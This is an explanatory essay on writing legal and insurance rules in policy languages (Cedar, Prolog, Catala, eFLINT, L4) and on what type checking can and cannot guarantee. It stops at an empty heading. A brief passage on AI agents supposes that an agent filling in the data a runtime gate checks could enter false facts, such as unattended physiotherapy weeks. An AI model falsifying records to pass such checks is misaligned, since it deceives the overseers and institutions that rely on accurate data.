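# Legal rules in machine-readable policy languages: what type checking can and cannot enforce in automated decisions

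## What does it mean to check a decision against a written rule?

Public bodies and companies make many decisions by applying rules. A benefits office pays claimants who meet the conditions in a statute, and a health insurer pays for treatments that meet the conditions in its coverage policy. A policy language is a formal language for writing such rules so that a program can apply them to a case. Computer scientists have written statutes in such languages since the early 1980s. Firms use policy languages to control who may open which file. Several governments have tried publishing legislation in executable form, a practice called rules as code.

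Once an agency automates a rule, the program can matter more than the document. In *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models*, Lopez, Picco and colleagues (2022) describe the code as the de facto policy because it is what most citizens experience. When someone reports that a computer has "checked" a decision against a rule, they could mean at least three different operations, each of which relies on assumptions about the world and the law.

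### An invented example

Suppose a health insurer's written policy covers an MRI scan of the lumbar (lower) spine if the patient has a warning sign of serious disease or nerve damage, or has had at least six weeks of conservative treatment without improvement. Conservative treatment means physiotherapy, painkillers and other care short of surgery. A doctor who wants the scan must first get the insurer's approval, called prior authorization. The insurer, the policy and the patients below are invented.

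A programmer turns the policy into a typed record and a one-line rule:

```
record Request
    weeks_of_treatment : whole number
    improved           : yes or no
    warning_sign       : yes or no

approve(r) = r.warning_sign or (r.weeks_of_treatment >= 6 and not r.improved)
```

The words after the colons are types. A type is a label for the kind of value an expression has, which determines the operations that make sense on it. For example, a program can compare a whole number with 6, and it can join yes-or-no values with "and", "or" and "not". The fields "improved" and "warning_sign" are predicates, named conditions that are true or false of a case. The programmer also has to decide when "warning_sign" is yes. She lists four conditions (a history of cancer, fever, a recent serious injury, loss of bladder control) and treats everything else as no. A policy engine, the program that evaluates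 rules on cases, then reads one record at a time and returns an answer.

| Patient | What happened | Weeks | Improved | Warning sign | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eight weeks of physiotherapy, no better | 8 | no | no | approve |
| B | Five weeks of physiotherapy; one leg is growing weaker, which is not on the list | 5 | no | no | refuse |
| C | The clinic entered eight weeks of physiotherapy; C never attended | 8 | no | no | approve |

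For A, the engine finds no warning sign, so the answer depends on the part in brackets. Eight is at least six and A has not improved, so the answer is yes. B fails the comparison with six and has nothing on the list, so the answer is no. C's record is identical to A's, so no rule over these three fields could treat them differently.

### Three things a program can check

Before the engine processes any patient's case, a type checker can confirm that the policy is well formed by checking that every expression in the rule fits its type. If the programmer had compared the number of weeks with the word "six", or misspelt "improved", the checker would reject the rule. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a working checker for Cedar, Amazon's language for deciding who may access what. Policy writers supply a schema, which lists the kinds of people, things and actions in their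 application and the attributes of each, and Cedar's validator checks each policy against it. The validator also warns about any policy that is useless because it will come out false for every possible request.

Skipping this step can do real harm. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores a policy that produces an error during evaluation. A prohibition with a misspelt attribute in it would then prohibit nothing. But a type checker of the ordinary sort has no objection to a programmer who types 60 where the policy has 6, since both are whole numbers. (Dependent types, which can mention particular values, move this boundary.)

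A different kind of check tests whether the policy as a whole has some stated property. Suppose the insurer adds another rule refusing any request with fewer than six weeks of treatment. Both rules are well formed, but they contradict each other when a patient develops a fever in the second week, because the patient qualifies for approval under one and refusal under the other. A rule for patients with more than six weeks of treatment and fewer than four would be unreachable, because no patient can meet both conditions.

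To find faults like these, one has to consider every possible record. If the number of weeks runs from 0 to 52, there are 53 × 2 × 2 = 212 records, and a program can try them all. Real policies refer to far too many values for that. Cedar's tools instead translate the policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or establishes that there are none. Cutler and colleagues demonstrate this on a small application for shared to-do lists. They rewrite some of its rules in a way that looks harmless, then use the solver to check whether the new set allows exactly the same requests as the old. The solver returns a counterexample, an intern who could list his own to-do lists before the change but cannot afterwards. On their example models, encoding and solving such a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The analysis does need a formal statement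 of the property, or a second set of formal rules, to compare the policy with, so someone must first think of what to check.

A compliance check evaluates a single decision against the encoded policy, given the recorded facts. An auditor can run it on last year's decisions. An insurer can also run it before a decision takes effect, using a component called a runtime gate to block whatever the policy does not allow. For instance, Cedar's engine refuses every request that no policy permits, and lets a prohibition override any permission.

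In symbols, P is the encoded rule, r is a record and d is a decision. Well-formedness means that evaluating P(r) never causes a type error. A property of the whole policy is a claim about P(r) for every possible r. Compliance means that P(r) = d for the record being decided. All three decisions in the table comply, including B's refusal and C's approval, and the policy is well formed and free of contradiction. None of these formulas includes the patient, the policy document or the law.

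### What the checks take for granted

The error in B's case is one of fidelity, the agreement between the encoded rule and the text it is meant to express. The written policy covers warning signs of nerve damage, and a leg that weakens week by week is one. The programmer's list omits it, so the code is narrower than the text. If the insurer had printed the same four-item list in the policy document, the encoding would be faithful, and B's objection would be to the policy itself. For many real terms, the text does not settle in advance which cases are covered. Legal theorists call this open texture.

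A solver can compare two formal policies, but here one of the two texts is in English. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) compares the problem to mathematics, where theorems can be rigorously derived from axioms but there is no equally rigorous way to justify the axioms. *Do Lawyers use Automated Reasoning?* (Libal, 2022) still listed the lack of tools for establishing that a logical version of a legal text is correct among the main drawbacks of existing approaches. Libal built an editor that translates the formal version back into English and shows it beside the original, so that a lawyer with no training in logic can compare the two. This seems useful, though he reported only first impressions from work with one German consultancy, and the check still depends on the lawyer's judgment.

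Lopez and colleagues describe the usual process for turning a policy into code. Business analysts interpret the policy, write it up in spreadsheets or loose pseudo-code, and work out which data the rules need. Developers then code the result for a particular engine. Each handover is a translation that can change the policy's meaning, and often nobody links the finished code to the passage it came from.

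C's case is a failure of grounding, the link between the data and the facts they are supposed to record. The encoding here may be perfect. The insurer could add a field for sessions attended, which might catch C, but somebody has to fill in that field too, and the engine will accept that entry without verifying it. The remedy lies outside the policy language, in attendance logs, audits and penalties for false entries.

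The remaining assumption is that the rule is valid, meaning that it has legal authority and the insurer lawfully applies it. Nothing in the table depends on this assumption. It would fail for A if the insurer had withdrawn the policy in January and left the program running, because A's approval would then comply with a rule that no longer binds anyone. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), lists as unresolved the legal status of machine-readable laws, version control, and how to find and correct errors in them. The legal status of machine-readable privacy policies is fairly clear. *SoK*, a survey of ways to express such policies (Morel and Pardo, 2020), finds that most legislation requires a notice in natural language for a privacy policy to have legal value, even if the company also keeps a machine-readable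 version for enforcement.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

The first large experiment of this kind ran into most of these difficulties, which its designers openly acknowledged. In 1983 a group at Imperial College in London set out to test whether Prolog could express legislation. A Prolog program is a collection of rules such as "A if B and C", and the computer tries to establish A by establishing B and C. The group chose the British Nationality Act 1981 because it was fairly self-contained and, at the time, free of case law. The Act was also controversial, and they hoped a formal version might clarify the controversy.

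A student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. By December, about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. Sergot and colleagues estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules.

Under the opening provision, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or has settled there. In the group's printed sample session, the user asks whether Peter, a baby born on 3 May 1983, is a citizen on 16 January 1984, confirms that he was born in the country, names his father, and answers further questions about the father. The program concludes that Peter is a citizen under section 1.1 and can display the chain of rules behind the conclusion. Every fact in the chain comes from the user, so,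 as with patient C, the program cannot detect a mistake about the father.

The Act also contains vague, undefined phrases, such as a requirement of good character. The group chose the simplest solution, which was to have the program assume that the vague condition holds and attach it to the answer: the person is a citizen, if he is of good character. They treated official discretion similarly. For a clause that lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances, they wrote one rule for the normal case and another that applies only if the Secretary of State decides to extend the limit. This looks right, because the decision stays with the person to whom the Act gives it. The vague phrases are harder to handle. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a short assessment from a research project on computational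 law, objects that the program relies on users to interpret them, while only courts and tribunals can settle their meaning authoritatively.

The word "not" caused the most instructive problem. Prolog treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails, which rests on the closed-world assumption that anything not known is false. This works well for exceptions, since a person who can't be shown to fall under an exception usually doesn't. It fails for abandoned babies. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent unless somebody shows the contrary. The obvious encoding of this clause uses Prolog's "not" throughout. When a baby's parents are unknown, the program cannot establish that a parent qualifies, so it concludes that neither does, treats that as the contrary shown, and withholds citizenship. Sergot and colleagues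 point out that this is the opposite of the Act's intended result. They worked around the problem by requiring the user to state explicitly that the parents lacked the qualifying status, and by raising the question only after somebody had identified both parents.

The faulty version is well formed and contains no contradictions. People found the error by comparing its result with the purpose of the clause. Patient B's refusal has the same cause, a list in which anything not mentioned counts as a no.

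While working through the same clause, the group also noticed that the Act has no provision for withdrawing the earlier conclusion if a foundling's parents later turn up and prove not to qualify. Finding such gaps while a law is still in draft remains one of the better arguments for writing law formally. The group wrote that they had not attempted to simulate legal reasoning, but critics still objected. Libal cites a 1986 article by P. Leith, *Fundamental errors in legal logic programming*, and says the critics' main point was that fitting law into a programming language requires further interpretation of the law.

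### Access control, rules as code and AI agents

Policy languages became established in computer security, where the terms are easier to handle. Large organisations had to set access rules separately in mail servers, networks and remote-access systems. According to the XACML specification, changing a security policy had become expensive and unreliable, and hardly anyone could get a single view of the safeguards in force. OASIS, a standards body, published version 1.0 of XACML, a common policy language, in February 2003 and version 3.0 in January 2013. In XACML, a policy decision point evaluates the rules, a policy enforcement point requests the decision and carries it out, and a policy information point supplies the data. The decision point can return "permit", "deny", "not applicable" or "indeterminate".

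Grounding is a much smaller worry in access control than in medicine or law. In Cedar's to-do application, the owner field determines who owns a list, whereas a clinic's entry about physiotherapy only reports a fact and can be wrong. Success in access control is therefore weaker evidence about statutes and insurance policies than it might appear.

Governments took up the idea as "rules as code", a term coined by a New Zealand team called Better Rules. Mohun and Roberts brought it to a wide official audience in 2020, proposing that governments issue an official machine-readable version of some rules alongside the ordinary text. At present, every agency and company that needs the rules in software translates them itself, and the translations can differ from each other and from the policy's intent. Teams in Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Jersey were experimenting with the idea by 2020,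 but Mohun and Roberts knew of no large-scale use inside any government. Dedicated languages such as Catala and L4 are part of the same effort.

People who use the name mean different things by it. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, arranges the projects along a spectrum. Towards the cautious end, drafters use software to catch a cross-reference to a section that does not exist, or a condition that nobody could ever satisfy, and the law remains a text that people can dispute in court. At the far end, a legislature would enact the code itself and computers would enforce it automatically. Diver's objection to the far end starts from the fact that computers process only the formal relations between symbols, not what the symbols mean in law. This is a strong objection to giving computers the final say, but a much weaker one to the drafting tools, which he also welcomes.

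Policy engines now also receive requests from AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, and carries them out through other software. An agent's request names who is asking, for what action and on which object, as an employee's does, so a runtime gate can refuse it on the same terms. The data may be less reliable if the agent itself fills in the record that the gate evaluates, because the party under control then also supplies the facts. Such an agent could easily enter C's eight weeks of physiotherapy whether or not they took place.

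## How are statutes and contracts written as code?

The MRI policy in the invented example fits on one line because it has no layered exceptions and imposes no duties. Most statutes state a general rule and make exceptions to it a few paragraphs later. Most contracts set out what people must do and what follows if they fail. Programmers can imitate both features in an ordinary programming language, but only by rearranging the text, so a lawyer can no longer compare the code with the legal text side by side. Several groups have therefore built languages designed for these features. Catala, from the French research institute Inria, focuses on exceptions, while L4, from a firm called Legalese, and eFLINT, from the University of Amsterdam, focus on duties.

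### General rules and their exceptions

Statutes state the general rule first and the exceptions later, so a reader can't tell from the opening sentence alone how the law applies. Programmers usually put the narrowest case first and a catch-all last, because the computer takes the first case that matches. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) uses section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code as its example. The section first lets people who sell their home exclude the profit from their taxable income if they owned the home and used it as their main residence for at least two of the five years before the sale. The next subsection limits the exclusion to $250,000. The paragraph after that raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and a later one withdraws the whole exclusion from anyone who used it in the past two years.

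In this kind of reasoning, new facts can overturn a conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. Under section 121, for example, learning that the seller filed jointly with a spouse can overturn the conclusion that the limit is $250,000. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, and default logic is one formal account of it. A default is written a : b / c, which means that if a holds and the known facts don't contradict b, then c follows. For the limit, a is "someone sold a qualifying home", b is "the higher limit for couples does not apply", and c is "the limit is $250,000". Prioritized default logic adds a ranking that settles what to conclude when two defaults apply and conflict. Sarah Lawsky, a law professor, argued that this version suits statutes best, and Merigoux and colleagues built Catala on it.

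Their version is simpler than the original. In an early design the program worked out the ranking as it ran, and the team found the result nearly impossible to explain. In the published language, the programmer fixes the ranking in advance by attaching each exception to the definition it overrides. Every quantity then has a tree, with the general definition at the root, exceptions above it, and exceptions to those exceptions further out. The compiler represents one node of the tree as

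⟨ e₁, …, eₙ | j : c ⟩

where the e's are exceptions, j is the condition of the general rule and c is its result. The program evaluates all the exceptions and then does one of four things:

- If exactly one exception produces a value, that value is the answer.
- If two or more produce values, the program stops with a conflict error.
- If none does and j is true, the answer is c.
- If none does and j is false, the node is empty. A node that has an empty node among its exceptions treats it as an exception that does not apply.

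### The sale of a home in Catala

Lightly simplified, the limit in section 121 looks like this in Catala:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

In the node notation, this is ⟨ ⟨ | A : $500,000 ⟩ | true : $250,000 ⟩, where A is the condition on couples.

Suppose Ann and Ben, a married couple who file jointly, sell their house at a gain of $400,000. Ann has owned it for six years, both have lived in it for the last four, and neither has claimed the exclusion before. Paragraph A applies because at least one spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the use test, and neither has made a recent claim. The program therefore uses the exception's $500,000 limit instead of the general figure, and the couple can exclude the whole gain.

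If Ben had moved in only a year before the sale, the exception would yield nothing. The limit would be $250,000, and $150,000 of the gain would remain taxable. (The statute gets to this figure by a longer route. For couples who fail the test in paragraph A, it adds up the limits that each spouse would have had if unmarried, which here means $250,000 for Ann and nothing for Ben. To express this, Merigoux and colleagues needed a separate module that runs the single-person rules once for each spouse.)

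If the word "exception" is deleted from the code, the compiler still accepts the program, because its form is valid, and the program still gives the right answer for all single filers. On Ann and Ben's original return, however, both definitions apply and neither outranks the other, so the program aborts. Merigoux and colleagues regard such a conflict as a sign of either a programmer's mistake or a fatal flaw in the law. A chain of "if" and "else" in an ordinary language would have used whichever definition came first. Aborting seems better, at least where someone is available to deal with the error, but the mistake stays hidden until the program processes a qualifying couple's return.

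The program also aborts when it needs a value and no rule supplies one. If the code had the rule for couples but no general limit, it would abort on a single filer's return. Yes-or-no conditions, however, are false in Catala unless a rule makes them true. Merigoux and colleagues say the law treats conditions the same way. This default is often right, but it allows the kind of error that hurt patient B. If a clerk enters an empty list of the periods when Ben lived in the house, the program treats him as failing the use test and computes the lower limit without warning.

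Writing the code also forced the team to settle points that the statute leaves implicit. Catala had no built-in notion of a year, so they wrote "two years" as 730 days, relying on a tax regulation that counts every year as 365 days. They also had to decide whether the two years of ownership and the two years of use must be the same two years. The periods can differ, so the code keeps separate lists of ownership periods and use periods.

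In Catala, each paragraph of the statute appears in the source file with its code directly underneath. This addresses the complaint of Lopez and colleagues that nobody can trace finished code back to the passage it came from. The layout also suits the process Merigoux and colleagues want, in which a lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together. At a French administration where Merigoux and colleagues interviewed staff, lawyers instead wrote a specification in prose and handed it to programmers, who then spent hours on the phone asking what it meant. Four two-hour sessions of joint work in Catala covered about 15% of section 121.

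### The proof, the students and the benefits simulator

To use a Catala program inside an existing computer system, an agency compiles it into an ordinary programming language. The most delicate step turns the tree of exceptions into plain functions. Merigoux and colleagues used F\*, a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs), to prove that this step preserves types and that the translated program produces the same value as the original. The proof took one person-month and about 3,500 lines, for a translation of about 100 lines. They found that the usual form of the theorem, in which every step of the original corresponds to some steps of the translation, was false for their design, so they instead proved that the original and the translation eventually reach a common point.

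The theorem does not apply to the code that the production compiler runs. The proof leaves out some features of the language, so the team wrote the translation twice and compared the two versions by eye. The proof does not cover the earlier steps, in which the compiler reads the source file and builds the tree. It also does not rule out mistakes in the source file. If a programmer types $520,000 instead of $250,000, the compiled program will use $520,000.

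Catching that kind of mistake is the lawyer's job, and the team ran a small study of whether lawyers could do it. The subjects were 18 French master's students in law who had never programmed. After a general introduction and a briefing on section 121, they spent ten minutes reading the code for the section's opening paragraph. Catala's designers had planted a bug in that code by replacing a "less than or equal" sign with "greater than or equal". The students filled in a questionnaire, asked the designers questions for fifteen minutes, and then filled in the questionnaire again. In the second round, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, and two of those seven had spotted the bug.

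Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour crash course. It can also be read less favourably, since five of the seven people willing to certify the program were certifying an incorrect one. The study is weak evidence for either view because the students were reading foreign tax law in an unfamiliar notation, and the team admits that the study lacks scientific rigour.

The work on French family benefits is more persuasive because the team found a real error. The state pays these benefits to households according to the number of dependent children, under 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The team encoded all of these rules in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law, and found no differences between their results and those of the government's official simulator. But the simulator had no option for a child in the custody of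 social services, so they turned to its source code, which is public as part of OpenFisca. The 365 lines of Python they examined omitted an exception in article L755-12, under which the income cap on the benefit does not apply to single-child families in overseas territories. OpenFisca's maintainers fixed the error after the team reported it.

Comparing outputs had not revealed the error. People who had just worked through every article found it by reading. Catala probably helped by making them go through the text piece by piece, but no proof or type checker was involved. The bug was in a simulator that estimates what families will receive, so it was less serious than it would have been in the software that pays them.

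By 2026 the Catala project had released version 1.1.0. Its *Version 1.1.0* release notes describe an extension for a popular code editor that shows which tests pass and lets users create new ones through a graphical interface. The documentation for the same version describes Catala as a research project whose compiler is "yet unstable", lacks some features and is partially certified. Merigoux and colleagues designed the language for taxes, benefits, pensions and other rules that officials can mostly apply without exercising judgement.

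### Duties, and a paradox about broken ones

A duty remains a duty even when someone breaks it, unlike a tax rule, which yields a number whatever the taxpayer does. Suppose a lease requires the tenant to pay the rent within seven days. A program can easily record that no rent arrived, but "rent_paid = no" does not show that the tenant should have paid, or what the landlord may now do about it. In *Why have a rules-as-code programming language now that AI solved coding?*, Gorissen argues that general-purpose languages lack duties, deadlines and remedies as basic constructs. He says programmers can simulate these constructs, but that doing so does not provide a type checker to enforce them. Gorissen works on L4 and has a product to promote, but academic researchers have made a similar point about existing policy languages. According to van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections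 on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, access-control languages such as XACML do not directly express obligations or legal powers.

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. The standard version defines all three in terms of the possible futures in which everyone complies with the rules.

| Notion | Formula | Meaning |
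|---|---|---|
| Obligation | O p | p happens in every compliant future |
| Permission | P p, short for ¬O¬p | p happens in at least one compliant future |
| Prohibition | F p, short for O¬p | p happens in no compliant future |

The symbol ¬ means "not". Two principles matter below. If p is obligatory, and it is obligatory that p leads to q, then q is obligatory. And nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

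In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a situation that this system can't represent properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives it with its most natural translation, where g stands for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming":

1. It ought to be that Jones goes. O g
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them. O(g → t)
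3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. ¬g → O¬t
4. He does not go. ¬g

These sentences contradict each other when translated into this logic, although in English they describe an ordinary lapse and seem consistent. O g and O(g → t) give O t, so Jones ought to tell. The fact ¬g and the rule ¬g → O¬t give O¬t, so he ought not to tell. The logic forbids having both. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a program reasoning this way could derive any duty. *Bridging between LegalRuleML and TPTP for Automated Normative Reasoning (extended version)* (Steen and Fuenmayor, 2022) gives the example of a duty to kill the neighbours.

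One obvious repair, translating both conditional sentences in the same way, makes one of the four sentences redundant. If both conditionals go inside the O, the rule about staying home becomes O(¬g → ¬t), which already follows from O g. Jones goes in every compliant future, so "if he does not go, he does not tell" is trivially true there because its condition is never met. If both conditionals stay outside the O, the rule about going becomes g → O t, which follows from the fact that Jones stays home, again because its condition is not met. In English, neither rule follows from the other sentences, so either translation loses part of the meaning.

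Contracts and statutes contain many duties of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a library rule that books must be returned by the due date and that anyone who returns them late must pay a fine. Any clause that sets a penalty or a remedy has the same structure, so a language for contracts must handle it.

Most philosophers give up one of the two inferences about Jones, but they disagree about which. Some keep the step from a fact to a duty, so that Jones, who is staying home, ought not to tell. This step has an ugly consequence in another well-known case. If a man is going to kill his mother, and anyone who does so ought to do it gently, then he has a duty to kill her gently, even though he could refrain. Others keep the step from one duty to another and treat "t is obligatory given g" as a single unit, O(t | g), which is true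 if Jones tells in all the best futures in which he goes. This removes the contradiction, but one can no longer infer what Jones ought to do now from the fact that he is staying home. Some who take this approach allow the inference if no one can still change that fact.

### Rules that can lose to other rules

Defeasible logic handles broken duties with much the same methods as exceptions. Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, define a defeasible theory as a set of facts, a set of rules, and a superiority relation that determines which rule wins when two conflict. A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule, written with the arrow ⇒, supports its conclusion unless there is contrary evidence. A defeater can block a conclusion but not establish one.

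Their example is a supply contract. Special orders get no discount, premium customers do get one, and goods in promotion do not. The premium rule overrides the special-order rule, and the promotion rule overrides the premium rule. A premium customer who places a special order therefore gets the discount, unless the item is in promotion. If the drafter had forgotten to rank the premium and promotion rules, the logic would draw no conclusion about whether a premium customer gets a discount on a promotional item, whereas Catala would abort. A billing program that treats "no conclusion" as "no discount" would then in effect apply the promotion rule without reporting the conflict.

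For broken duties, Lam and Hashmi add an operator, ⊗. The expression a ⊗ b means that a is the duty and that, if someone violates it, b becomes the duty. The supplier in their contract must replace damaged goods within three working days or else refund the purchaser and pay a $1,000 penalty, so replacement goes before the ⊗ and the refund with the penalty after it. Applied to Jones, their definitions give:

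```
r1:        ⇒ (duty)  go ⊗ not tell
r2:   go   ⇒ (duty)  tell
fact: not go
```

Rule r1 has no conditions, so Jones has a duty to go. The fact is that he does not go, which violates this duty, so r1 then yields a duty not to tell. Rule r2 would yield a duty to tell, but only if Jones goes, so the logic discards r2 and no contradiction arises. If we change the fact to "go", r1 yields only its first item, the duty to go, and r2 yields the duty to tell. Neither rule is redundant, because a defeasible rule is not true merely because its condition is false.

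This works because r2 depends on what Jones does, and his duty to go is not enough to trigger it. The encoding can therefore derive a duty from a fact but not from another duty, and the case of the gentle murderer still applies to it. This trade-off seems reasonable for contracts, because when a supplier fails to replace damaged goods, both parties want to know what the supplier owes now.

The definitions would also let a programmer write r2 with "Jones has a duty to go" as its condition. Then r1 and r2 would support opposite duties, and neither duty would follow unless the programmer ranked the rules. The logic avoids contradiction either way, but what Jones ought to do depends on a choice that the English sentences do not obviously settle.

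LegalRuleML, an XML format from OASIS for exchanging legal rules between systems, leaves that choice open. A LegalRuleML document records the legal sources, dates and jurisdictions of the rules, the context in which each interpretation applies, and the rules themselves, with tags for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Nobody runs such a document directly, so Lam and Hashmi wrote a translation into defeasible logic. Steen and Fuenmayor stress that the standard deliberately does not fix what the tags mean. They translate LegalRuleML into a form that general-purpose theorem provers can read, and let the user pick the logic. The same encoding of Jones's situation may be contradictory, redundant or fine, depending on the logic. They also note that no logic yet found deals with all the known paradoxes, which is a decent argument for leaving the choice open. However, two agencies could then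 share one file and disagree about what it requires.

### Powers and duties in eFLINT

Deontic logic takes duties as given, but somebody usually creates them. At an auction, for example, the auctioneer creates the highest bidder's duty to pay by closing the bidding. eFLINT has two pairs of concepts that the jurist Wesley Hohfeld used to analyse such relations. One person's duty corresponds to another's claim that they perform it, and one person's power to change another's legal position corresponds to the other's liability to have it changed.

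Van Binsbergen and colleagues demonstrate it with an auction. A payment duty has a holder (the bidder), a claimant (the auctioneer), a price, and a condition for violation, which is undue delay in paying. The action of ending the bidding creates such a duty for the highest bidder, and this is how the program represents the auctioneer's power. In their script, the minimum price of a watch is 100 and each further bid adds 20. Three bidders raise their hands five times in all, Bob last, and David the auctioneer closes the sale. Bob then has a duty to pay David 100 + 4 × 20 = 180. (The explanation in the paper gives 140, which would be correct if each bid added 10.)

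eFLINT also separates what people may do from what their actions bring about. If Chloe, one of the bidders, takes it on herself to open the bidding on a clock, the program records a violation and puts the clock on display anyway. A gate like Cedar's would have refused her request. Van Binsbergen and colleagues argue that no system can prevent every violation by design, partly because some duties require a person to act and software can't make them. A program that has no way to represent a breach can't work out the penalty for it either.

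eFLINT can also handle the problem of the abandoned babies in the British Nationality Act. By default, it treats a fact that nobody has asserted or derived as false, much as Prolog does. But a programmer can declare a type of fact to be "open", and the program then raises an error when it needs such a fact and does not have it. With parentage declared open, the program would prompt for more information about a foundling instead of withholding citizenship. The programmer still has to foresee which facts need this treatment. People also still have to interpret the norms and classify the events of a case, such as deciding whether a raised hand was a bid. Van Binsbergen and colleagues leave both tasks outside the automated part because parties may disagree about them in court.

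### Duties as types in L4

L4 gives duties a type of their own. An L4 rule can return a number or a yes-or-no value, or it can return a value of type DEONTIC, which represents an obligation (MUST), a permission (MAY) or a prohibition (SHANT) together with what comes next. The keyword HENCE introduces what follows if the party complies, and LEST introduces what follows a breach. Gorissen describes a clause from a residential lease which, in simplified notation, looks like this:

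```
tenant MUST pay the rent within 7 days
    HENCE  the lease continues
    LEST   landlord MAY issue a notice of breach
```

LEST has the same function here as ⊗. Since duties have their own type, the checker can reject a program that has a number where a duty belongs. The branches suit contracts better than they suit Jones's case, because a HENCE branch opens only after the party has fulfilled the earlier duty, and Jones would presumably phone his neighbours before setting out. The order of events causes less trouble in a lease, where notices and penalties do come after the breach.

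In May 2026 the documentation for this type contained a mistake about prohibition. *Type Theory*, a Legalese page for advanced users, has a table that explains MUST as necessity (□, "in every compliant future") and SHANT as "negated necessity" (¬□). The text below the table says that a forbidden act happens in no compliant future, but wrongly equates this with negating the necessity operator. If p is the act, "in no compliant future" is □¬p, necessarily not p, which is the usual definition of prohibition. The table's ¬□p means only that p is not necessary, so at least one compliant future lacks it.

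If "the tenant SHANT sublet" is read as □¬p, a tenant who sublets is in breach. The table instead reads it as ¬□p, which means only that the tenant need not sublet. That reading would also make every optional act count as prohibited. If a lease allows subletting without requiring it, the tenant sublets in some compliant futures and not in others, so "the tenant MAY sublet" and "the tenant SHANT sublet" are both true.

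A type checker can't tell the two readings apart. Written as definitions, they are:

```
shant(p) = must(not p)
shant(p) = not must(p)
```

In the logic, "not" and "must" each take a statement and return a statement, so they can go in either order and both definitions have the same type. In L4, a rule containing SHANT has the type DEONTIC under either reading. Type checking does not test which futures comply. The slip may well be confined to the documentation, since a wrong symbol in a table does not change what the software does. To find out, someone would have to run the clause on a tenant who sublets and see whether L4 reports a breach.

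## What does a type checker prove about a rule?

Both definitions of SHANT pass because a type checker establishes only that a program never applies an operation to the wrong kind of value, a guarantee called type soundness. More expressive types can capture more of a rule, and can even prevent a program from approving a scan without a proof that the request meets the policy's conditions. Such types catch mistakes that an ordinary checker misses, but they don't detect false records.

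### Type soundness

Software Foundations' *Properties of STLC*, a textbook chapter on a small teaching language, builds the guarantee from two theorems. Progress means that a well-typed expression is either a finished value or can take another evaluation step. Preservation means that each step leaves the type unchanged. Together, they imply that a well-typed program never gets stuck, where "stuck" means that it has not reached a value but no rule of the language applies. The comparison 8 >= "six" is stuck because the language has no rule for comparing a number with a word.

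For patient A, who had eight weeks of physiotherapy without improvement, the MRI rule evaluates like this:

```
no or (8 >= 6 and not no)
no or (yes and not no)
no or (yes and yes)
no or yes
yes
```

Every line has the type yes-or-no, as preservation requires, and progress guarantees that the evaluation doesn't stop before the last line. But type soundness doesn't determine whether the answer is yes or no. The rule "approve(r) = no", which refuses everybody, is equally well typed. In most languages a well-typed program can also run forever, because an endless loop always has a next step.

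Amazon's team proved a theorem of this kind for Cedar using Lean, a dependently typed programming language and proof assistant. According to de Moura's slides *Lean* (2026), evaluating any policy that Cedar's validator accepts produces a boolean, meaning a yes or a no. The theorem is about a model of Cedar written in Lean, but customers run a separate implementation written in Rust. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, the team runs both on millions of random inputs and compares the outputs. This is good evidence that they agree, though weaker than a proof.

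Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness*, call the usual form of the theorem "rather weak" because it applies only to programs that are entirely well typed. An insurer's system may well not meet that condition. Even if the coverage rule is in a typed policy language, the web form and database that supply its data are probably in other languages, and the theorem does not apply to them.

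### Days, weeks and negative durations

Suppose a clinic's system reports treatment in days, and the insurer's programmer copies the number straight into the field for weeks. Both are whole numbers, so the type checker accepts the program. A patient with 42 days of physiotherapy is recorded as having 42 weeks. The engine's answer is still right, because 42 days is exactly the required six weeks. But a patient with 14 days is recorded as having 14 weeks, and the engine approves the scan after only two weeks of treatment.

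To prevent this, the programmer can define separate types, Days and Weeks, with a conversion function between them that divides by seven. Copying a value of type Days into a field of type Weeks is now a type error, and the checker rejects the program before it processes any patient. However, the program still treats any number a clerk enters in the box marked "weeks" as a value of type Weeks. If the clerk enters 42 and means days, the record will still be wrong.

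Type checking also allows negative numbers if Weeks is only a label on an ordinary integer. Suppose the program calculates the duration of treatment by subtracting the start date from the end date, and the clinic has entered the two dates the wrong way round. Eight weeks becomes −8, so the engine compares −8 with 6 and refuses.

A refinement type adds a condition to an existing type:

```
treatment : { w : Weeks | w >= 0 }
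```

The checker must now prove that the condition holds wherever the program produces such a value. It can't do this for the difference between two arbitrary dates, so it rejects the program until the programmer adds a test, for example one that returns the form to the clinic if the end date comes before the start date. Without examining the dates themselves, the checker confirms that no path through the program skips the test.

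Refinements can also catch some wrong constants. If the programmer limits durations to between 0 and 52 weeks and gives the threshold the same type, the checker will reject 60 entered by mistake for 6, but it will accept 16 because it is within the range.

### Approvals that require a proof

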